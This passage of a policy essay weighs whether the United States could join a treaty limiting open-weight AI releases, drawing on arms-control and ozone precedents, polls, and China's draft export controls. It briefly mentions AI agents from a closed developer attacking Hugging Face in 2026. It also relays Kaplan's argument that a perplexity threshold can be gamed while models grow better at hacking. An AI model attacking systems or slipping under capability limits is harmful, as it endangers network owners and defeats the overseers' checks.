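OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to closed models. If nobody could publish a model close to theirs, they could charge more and would lose fewer customers to Chinese developers. GoodTech accuses the makers of closed models of using talk of catastrophe to demand rules that forbid open code. Roytburg argues more mildly that extensive testing and verification are easiest for a few well-funded companies.

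The accusation overstates what happened at the Security Council session. The proposals that Xinhua describes contain no ban on open code, and they would burden closed developers too. Amodei wants the government to be able to block his own company's products, and he promised the Council to "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, according to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026). OpenAI also publishes some weights. But the commercial advantage is real, and a company can sincerely support a safety rule while preferring the version that hurts its rivals more.

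The people who defend open models also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips, and Delangue runs the site that hosts the models. Who profits therefore doesn't settle whether the danger is real, and evidence from people who sell neither open nor closed models is more useful. Bengio acknowledged to the Council that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed how the agents behaved. For open models, the best such evidence is the British and American governments' tests of Kimi K3.

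The objection that a limit would favor closed developers is more useful for deciding how to design one than whether to have one. Governments could set the threshold using their own tests, without giving the companies a vote. They could also subject closed models to the same tests, pay for testing small developers' models, and exempt anything no more dangerous than what people can already download. Closed developers would still gain something from a limit on the most capable models. Whether that gain is acceptable depends on how much harm the limit prevents, and people who think the danger is small will reasonably conclude that it isn't.

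### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This was a considerable change for Brockman, who had helped fund the campaign against strict AI rules a year earlier, or at least a sign that he prefers limits the industry sets for itself.

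OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and it tends to fall as developers train larger models on more data.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text,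 so a model could become more dangerous while staying under the limit. Kaplan's objections are convincing, and a treaty on weights should not use perplexity as its main threshold either. Testing dangerous abilities directly is harder, but it would be a better basis for a limit.

The two companies disagree much more about the measure than about the idea of a limit. That is encouraging for supporters of international rules, but an agreement between laboratories would not bind any government, and American antitrust law might make it hard for competitors to agree to hold back their products. Such an agreement would also do little about open weights unless Moonshot AI and Z.ai joined.

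If they did join, the requirement for adequate safeguards could become a release limit in practice. A developer publishing a model above the limit would have to show that its safeguards withstood fine-tuning, while OpenAI could rely on controls that work only in a closed service. Nvidia would then have good reason to oppose the plan, even though the plan's basic idea doesn't single out open models.

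### What the polls measured

Americans generally tell pollsters that they want AI to develop more carefully. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 adults. Eighty percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules.

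The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults about superhuman AI that autumn. Sixty-four percent thought that developers should never build it, or should not build it until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until those conditions are met, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, but Gallup's result points in the same direction.

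Neither question was about a treaty, and a person who wants American rules may not want to make promises to China. Gallup's choice between safety and speed also left out Trump's most frequent argument, that China will win if America slows down. Neither question covered open weights, which many respondents would not have heard of. Both surveys came before the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

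Polls like these are also weak evidence of how senators would vote. People can hold an opinion on AI without choosing a candidate because of it, and a national majority doesn't show what voters in Texas or Ohio think. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether the United States should agree with China to stop companies in both countries from publishing models that can break into computer networks, even if American businesses then had to pay for closed ones. They could also give some respondents the argument that China might cheat, to see how much support remains.

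## The conditions under which the United States has joined restrictive treaties

The United States has joined treaties that forbid it to make certain weapons or that limit which chemicals its companies may produce. It has also turned down treaties that seemed less restrictive. Comparing the two groups gives a rough idea of what a treaty on open weights would need for the Senate to approve it and a president to ratify it.

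| Treaty | What it limits | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | Senate consented 83–15 on 13 March 1969 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Making and stockpiling biological weapons | Senate consented 90–0 on 16 December 1974 |
| Montreal Protocol | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Senate consented 83–0 on 14 March 1988 |
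| Chemical Weapons Convention | Making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons | Senate consented 74–26 on 24 April 1997, with 28 conditions |
| Kyoto Protocol | Rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions | Signed in 1998; no president sent it to the Senate |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | All nuclear test explosions | Signed in 1996; Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 in favour and 51 against |
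| Verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention | Would have added declarations and inspections | Rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 |

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but never ratified either. In 2001 it rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and that December it tried to shut down the forum negotiating the protocol, though it remained a party to the convention.

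Six conditions recur in the cases where the United States joined. None of them separates the two groups cleanly.

### Giving up little

President Nixon gave up biological weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. On 25 November 1969 he renounced all methods of biological warfare and confined the American programme to defensive research. He added toxins the following February, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. The United States signed the convention in April 1972. Wright suggests that Nixon's decision was partly a compromise, in which he renounced the weapons with the least military use and kept herbicides and tear gas for Vietnam. Those two exceptions delayed the Senate's approval of the convention for two years. After the Ford administration dealt with them, no senator voted against it, as Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1117*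 shows.

The other treaties also required the United States to give up fairly little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let it keep its nuclear weapons while most other members promised never to acquire any. *National Security Decision Memorandum 6* (Kissinger, 1969) records Nixon's instruction that officials present the treaty as creating no new American commitments abroad. Before the Montreal Protocol, the United States had banned most aerosol cans that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals the protocol restricted. In 1985, Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons, twelve years before the Senate approved the convention that required their destruction.

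The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty counts against this condition. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and Clinton promised to continue the moratorium right after the Senate rejected the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. The treaty would not have changed what the country was doing. Many opponents objected to losing the option to test, because they doubted that scientists could keep ageing warheads reliable for decades without it.

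A limit on publishing the most capable weights would have little effect on the leading American laboratories at present, since they keep their best models closed. But the government wants American open models to become a world standard, and it would be giving up that ambition and the option of releasing such models later. It would also be hard to repeat Nixon's sequence of renouncing biological weapons first and agreeing to a treaty afterwards. He could act alone because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack, but if Washington alone renounced powerful open models, developers abroad would build on Chinese ones.

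### Binding the main rival

The United States and the Soviet Union put forward a draft of the Biological Weapons Convention together in Geneva on 5 August 1971. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could not take effect until both had ratified it. Senator Thomas Dodd wanted an explicit understanding that the two countries would deposit their ratifications at the same time. The Senate rejected this by 79 votes to 15, according to Voteview. Both governments still deposited their ratifications on 5 March 1970, the day the treaty took effect, according to the Nixon Foundation.

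The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to trust or even like each other to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Message to the Senate Requesting Advice and Consent to Ratification*, Nixon (1969) explained that he had opposed ratifying the treaty the previous autumn, just after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. He still condemned the invasion but now thought the treaty served the national interest.

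The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set no emissions limits for its rival China or for India. In July 1997, five months before negotiators finished the protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution. In it, senators advised against signing any climate agreement that limited rich countries' emissions unless it also set limits for developing countries over the same period. They also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol, but Clinton never asked for the Senate's consent, and George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

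The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial exception. The United States ratified it in April 1997, but Russia did not until that November. The Senate considered making the president wait for Russia, then dropped the idea. Russia had at least signed, and the two countries had made bilateral agreements on chemical weapons in 1989 and 1990, according to an official history reprinted in Environment Hawaii's *U.S. Senate Has Not Yet Ratified International Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997). A rival's participation is also not enough by itself. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty even though Russia and China had both signed it and it could not take effect without them.

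For open weights, Kyoto is probably the closest comparison. A country that stays outside a limit on weights takes customers from American firms, as China would have under Kyoto, whereas a country that secretly keeps chemical weapons gains a military capability but no customers. The Senate's 95–0 vote is a good indication of how it would receive a treaty that exempted Chinese developers.

### Would China accept a limit?

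The best recent evidence is the draft export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026. Nanfengchuang (2026), a Chinese magazine, reports that the draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- at least 10^26 computing operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the ten most capable models in the world

President Biden's 2023 order used the same number of operations, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill does too, so officials in the two countries have settled on the same figure. The ranking test is strange because it always covers ten models, however dangerous they are.

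Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would exceed the threshold. But the magazine expects the open versions of K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max to be exempt, because the draft excludes technology that is already public. Baidu's Ernie 5.0 is about as large but closed, so it would not be exempt. The American testing framework has a similar gap, since it also leaves out models that nobody can withdraw.

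The commerce ministry promised automatic licences for new open-source releases, so that developers could publish almost as soon as they applied, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the draft. Exporters had to start registering at once, before the rules were final. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to a state-linked account quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

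The draft would therefore do little to limit releases, though two of its items could become release limits. One would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and the other would restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. The ministry explained that criminals or other non-state actors could use such tools against any country, a concern close to the dangers Bessent has said he wants to discuss. It isn't clear whether a general model that can write working attack code would count as prohibited technology. If officials decided that it did, China would have a limit based on hacking ability before the United States did.

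In his July speech in Shanghai, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), President Xi encouraged open source and also called for preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Graham Webster argues in Tech Policy Press that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance openness and control. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could lead it to stop open releases, but he doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the government already controls who can reach a large audience online.

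Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that analysts thought tighter rules might be imminent. Most signs since then have suggested otherwise. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) celebrated the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 27 November, twelve days after the public comment period on the draft ended. State media treat open models as a national success, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that they have been downloaded more than 10 billion times.

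China looks unwilling to accept a limit now. But it is building a licensing system that could enforce one, and officials who grant licences automatically can stop doing so. An American president would need a new law to be confident of doing the same. If the two countries ever agree on a limit, China may well be able to apply it first.

### Catching cheats without giving up secrets

The Biological Weapons Convention had no provisions for verifying compliance, according to a history from A.T. Still University. The Soviet Union joined it and kept running a very large secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. The United States had joined without any means of detecting such violations, presumably because it had decided that it did not want biological weapons whatever the Soviets did. So verification is not always a necessary condition for joining a treaty, and it matters less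 when a government would keep to the limit anyway.

By 2001 negotiators had drafted a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments would have declared relevant laboratories and factories, and inspectors would have visited some of them. The Bush administration argued that the visits would not catch violators, because someone can make a biological weapon in a small laboratory that looks like any other. It also thought they would expose the secrets of American biodefence programmes and drug companies. It was reasonable to object to inspections that would expose secrets while detecting few violations, even if the administration exaggerated these problems.

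The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors into ordinary commercial plants, and sometimes into undeclared sites at short notice. The Senate approved it, but added protections that bind the president (U.S. Senate, 1997). Samples that inspectors take in the United States may not be sent to a foreign laboratory. Officials must get a search warrant if an owner refuses an inspection. Every year, the president must certify that the limits on the most dangerous chemicals are not significantly harming American firms.

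Open weights should meet this condition more easily than most weapons do, because publication is visible and a developer about to publish has few secrets left to protect in the weights. Rules for testing before release could follow the Senate's 1997 conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required chemical samples to stay in the United States. Copies of an unpublished model would also stay in the country.

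If treaty supporters also sought inspections of data centres to catch secret training, they could lose the votes of senators who would accept a simple limit on publication. The inspections would add little to that limit, and the rejection of the 2001 protocol is a warning against including them.

### Companies that gain or have substitutes

The Montreal Protocol is the standard example of an industry coming to support a treaty. In 1986 a spokesman for DuPont, a leading maker of CFCs, said there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *This Day in History*. The word "unilateral" was important because American producers feared that Congress would restrict them but not their foreign rivals. Later that year they endorsed some international limit.

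DuPont was slower to give up CFCs. According to the chronology in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, three senators asked the company to stop making them in February 1988, and its chairman refused in early March. The Senate approved the treaty that month. Three weeks after the refusal, DuPont announced that it would stop production as substitutes became available. This commitment came after the Senate vote, so it cannot have caused the treaty's approval.

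American chemical companies lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because members would restrict trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. They also faced a deadline, because the convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States joined. Spring (1997), an opponent of the convention at the Heritage Foundation, called the deadline artificial in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, but the trade restrictions were real. A treaty on open weights that could not take effect without both the United States and China would put no such pressure on the Senate.

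Much of American industry opposed Kyoto, and drug companies disliked the 2001 protocol. The early arms treaties provide little evidence about the importance of industry support, because they mainly restricted governments. A limit on open weights would restrict companies, so Montreal and Kyoto are better precedents.

Developers of closed models would gain from a limit on open weights, but companies that build their business on open models are in a worse position than DuPont was. DuPont could sell its CFC customers a replacement, whereas a start-up that publishes its models has no replacement product unless it closes them.

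Reagan also had a calculation that favoured the treaty. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) reports that his own economic team found that doing nothing would cost far more than banning the chemicals, and that this helped tip the debate inside the White House. An analysis for open weights would start with a simple formula:

reduction in yearly risk needed = yearly cost of the limit ÷ damage from one attack

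Suppose, for illustration, that the limit cost users $5 billion a year and that a major attack would do $500 billion of damage. The limit would then be worth having if it cut the annual chance of such an attack by at least one percentage point. Economists could probably estimate the cost to users, but the effect on risk is harder to estimate. Scientists could work out roughly how many skin cancers a thinner ozone layer would cause, but nobody has comparable data on how many attacks would be prevented by keeping a model unpublished. A president could therefore pick numbers that made almost any limit look foolish or worthwhile, depending on whether he or she was sceptical or worried.

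### A shock that makes the danger plain

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two months earlier, governments had agreed on a framework treaty with no specific limits, according to EARTH Magazine's *Montreal Protocol Signed*. The shock led governments to agree on limits in September 1987, before scientists had firm proof of what caused the hole. Similarly, the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, after Iraq had used poison gas in the 1980s and a cult had released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

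The Non-Proliferation Treaty was more a response to a forecast than to a shock. *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Firmage, 1969) quotes President Kennedy's fear that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. No biological attack preceded the Biological Weapons Convention, so the United States can join a restrictive treaty without a shock.

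A shock is not sufficient either. A shock helps a treaty when people can see that the treaty would have prevented it. In autumn 2001, only weeks after Washington had rejected the verification protocol, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died in the worst biological attack in the country's history. That December the administration still tried to end the negotiations altogether. This had some logic, because an inspection system for foreign governments would not obviously have stopped a person with access to a laboratory.

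By that standard, the AI incidents of summer 2026 do little to strengthen the case for a limit on open weights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a closed developer, so the attack supports rules on how laboratories test their agents. The case for a limit on open weights would be stronger if investigators traced a serious attack to an open-weight model.

Such a shock would also come late. The ozone layer began to recover slowly when countries stopped making CFCs, but a treaty signed after a disaster with a published model could only cover later models. Supporters would do better to argue from a forecast, as Kennedy did.

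### Exemptions, Senate conditions and a way out

The restrictive treaties that the United States has joined all allow legitimate uses. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may keep dangerous organisms for vaccines and defensive research, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects civilian nuclear power. Each treaty also lets members withdraw. If extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Biological Weapons Convention with three months' notice, and the Chemical Weapons Convention with 90 days' notice. The Montreal Protocol made members wait four years before they could give a year's notice.

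But Kyoto also allowed withdrawal, and so did the test ban, with six months' notice. Because all these treaties have a withdrawal clause, the clause cannot explain why the Senate supported some and not others. The United States would almost certainly refuse a treaty without one, but adding one wins few votes.

How the president handled the Senate seems to have mattered more. Clinton's officials spent months bargaining over the Chemical Weapons Convention. Supporters and opponents agreed on 28 conditions, and the Senate removed five "killer" conditions that would have prevented ratification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. Clinton wrote in his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that the conditions covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern". Twenty-nine Republicans voted in favour. The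 test ban was a different treaty, but the preparation for its vote also differed. Republican leaders called that vote two and a half years later, at less than two weeks' notice, and only four Republicans supported the treaty.

A president who wanted a treaty on open weights should start talking to doubtful senators while the text can still change. The Senate could also require the president to certify each year that China was complying and that American developers were not falling behind because of the limit.

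Any limit on open weights would need a way to update its threshold, and the Montreal Protocol offers one. A two-thirds vote of its members could tighten the cuts in chemicals already on the list, if the countries in the majority also accounted for at least half of all consumption. The new limits then bound every member, including those that had voted against them. Reagan, who disliked regulation, thus accepted a treaty that let other countries impose stricter limits on American companies, which today's officials would call global governance. A treaty on open weights could use weighted voting to require both American and Chinese consent for any change, although either country could then block a necessary one.

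### A suppliers' arrangement instead

A president who could not meet these conditions might try something weaker. The Missile Technology Control Regime began in April 1987 as an understanding among seven rich democracies, including the United States, and now has 35 members. It is a political commitment rather than a treaty, so it did not need a Senate vote, and it has no inspectors. The members agree on a list of missiles and parts, and each applies the list through its own export laws. They promise a strong presumption against exporting the most sensitive items, such as complete rockets that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others so that they do not make the sale instead.

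The Missile Technology Control Regime suits American habits because membership is selective, each government enforces the rules at home, and the United States keeps its freedom to act. In 2020 the first Trump administration decided on its own to treat many large drones as less sensitive than the regime's guidelines had implied, because it wanted to sell them. Since the guidelines are not a treaty, no partner could accuse it of a breach. That flexibility is also the arrangement's weakness, because China could use it in the same way.

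The members of an arrangement on weights would be the few countries whose companies train frontier models. They would agree on a list of dangerous abilities and on a presumption against releasing models that have them. If American testers advised against publishing a model, the US government would tell the Chinese government, and Chinese officials would closely examine any equally capable model before letting a company publish it. Members could revise the list every few months without renegotiating a treaty.

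The missile regime would need two large changes before it could do this. Its controls exclude technology in the public domain, as do American export law and China's draft. Each member would first have to remove that exclusion from its own law, and in the United States the change would face the same First Amendment challenge as a treaty.

China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004 and is still not a member, although it has promised to follow much of the regime's export control list. The regime has been useful without China because a missile programme needs many parts and years of help, so denying some of them slows it down. Even so, North Korea, which is also outside the regime, sold missiles to several countries. An agreement on open weights that left out China would accomplish very little, because a single publisher outside the agreement could supply everyone.

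A small arrangement that included China could work, at least for a while. It would probably consist of parallel export rules in both countries and a promise to consult before large releases. Trump could accept that without a Senate vote or a new body, but he would still have to give up the exemption for open models at home.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Seven cases are too few to show which conditions matter. The conditions also come from the same cases that are supposed to test them, and it is easy to find reasons for a vote once the result is known. A different selection would change the findings somewhat. Including the 1997 treaty banning landmines, for example, would strengthen the evidence for the first condition, because the United States stayed out largely to keep its mines in Korea. The selection also omits treaties that diplomats never drafted because they knew Washington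 would refuse.

The outcomes also depended on individual people and on luck. The test ban needed 19 more votes in the Senate and might have passed if there had been more Democrats. A president less interested in the ozone layer than Reagan might have listened to the advisers who opposed the Montreal Protocol.

The largest difference between these treaties and one on open weights is in what they restrict. Each missile and each tonne of CFCs has to be produced, so a country that breaks a limit for a year does a year's worth of damage, whereas a company does all the damage by publishing a model once. A treaty on weights would therefore have to prevent nearly every prohibited release, a standard that none of these treaties has met. None of them barred private citizens from publishing something they had made, either, so they offer little guidance on how senators or judges would react to such a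 ban.
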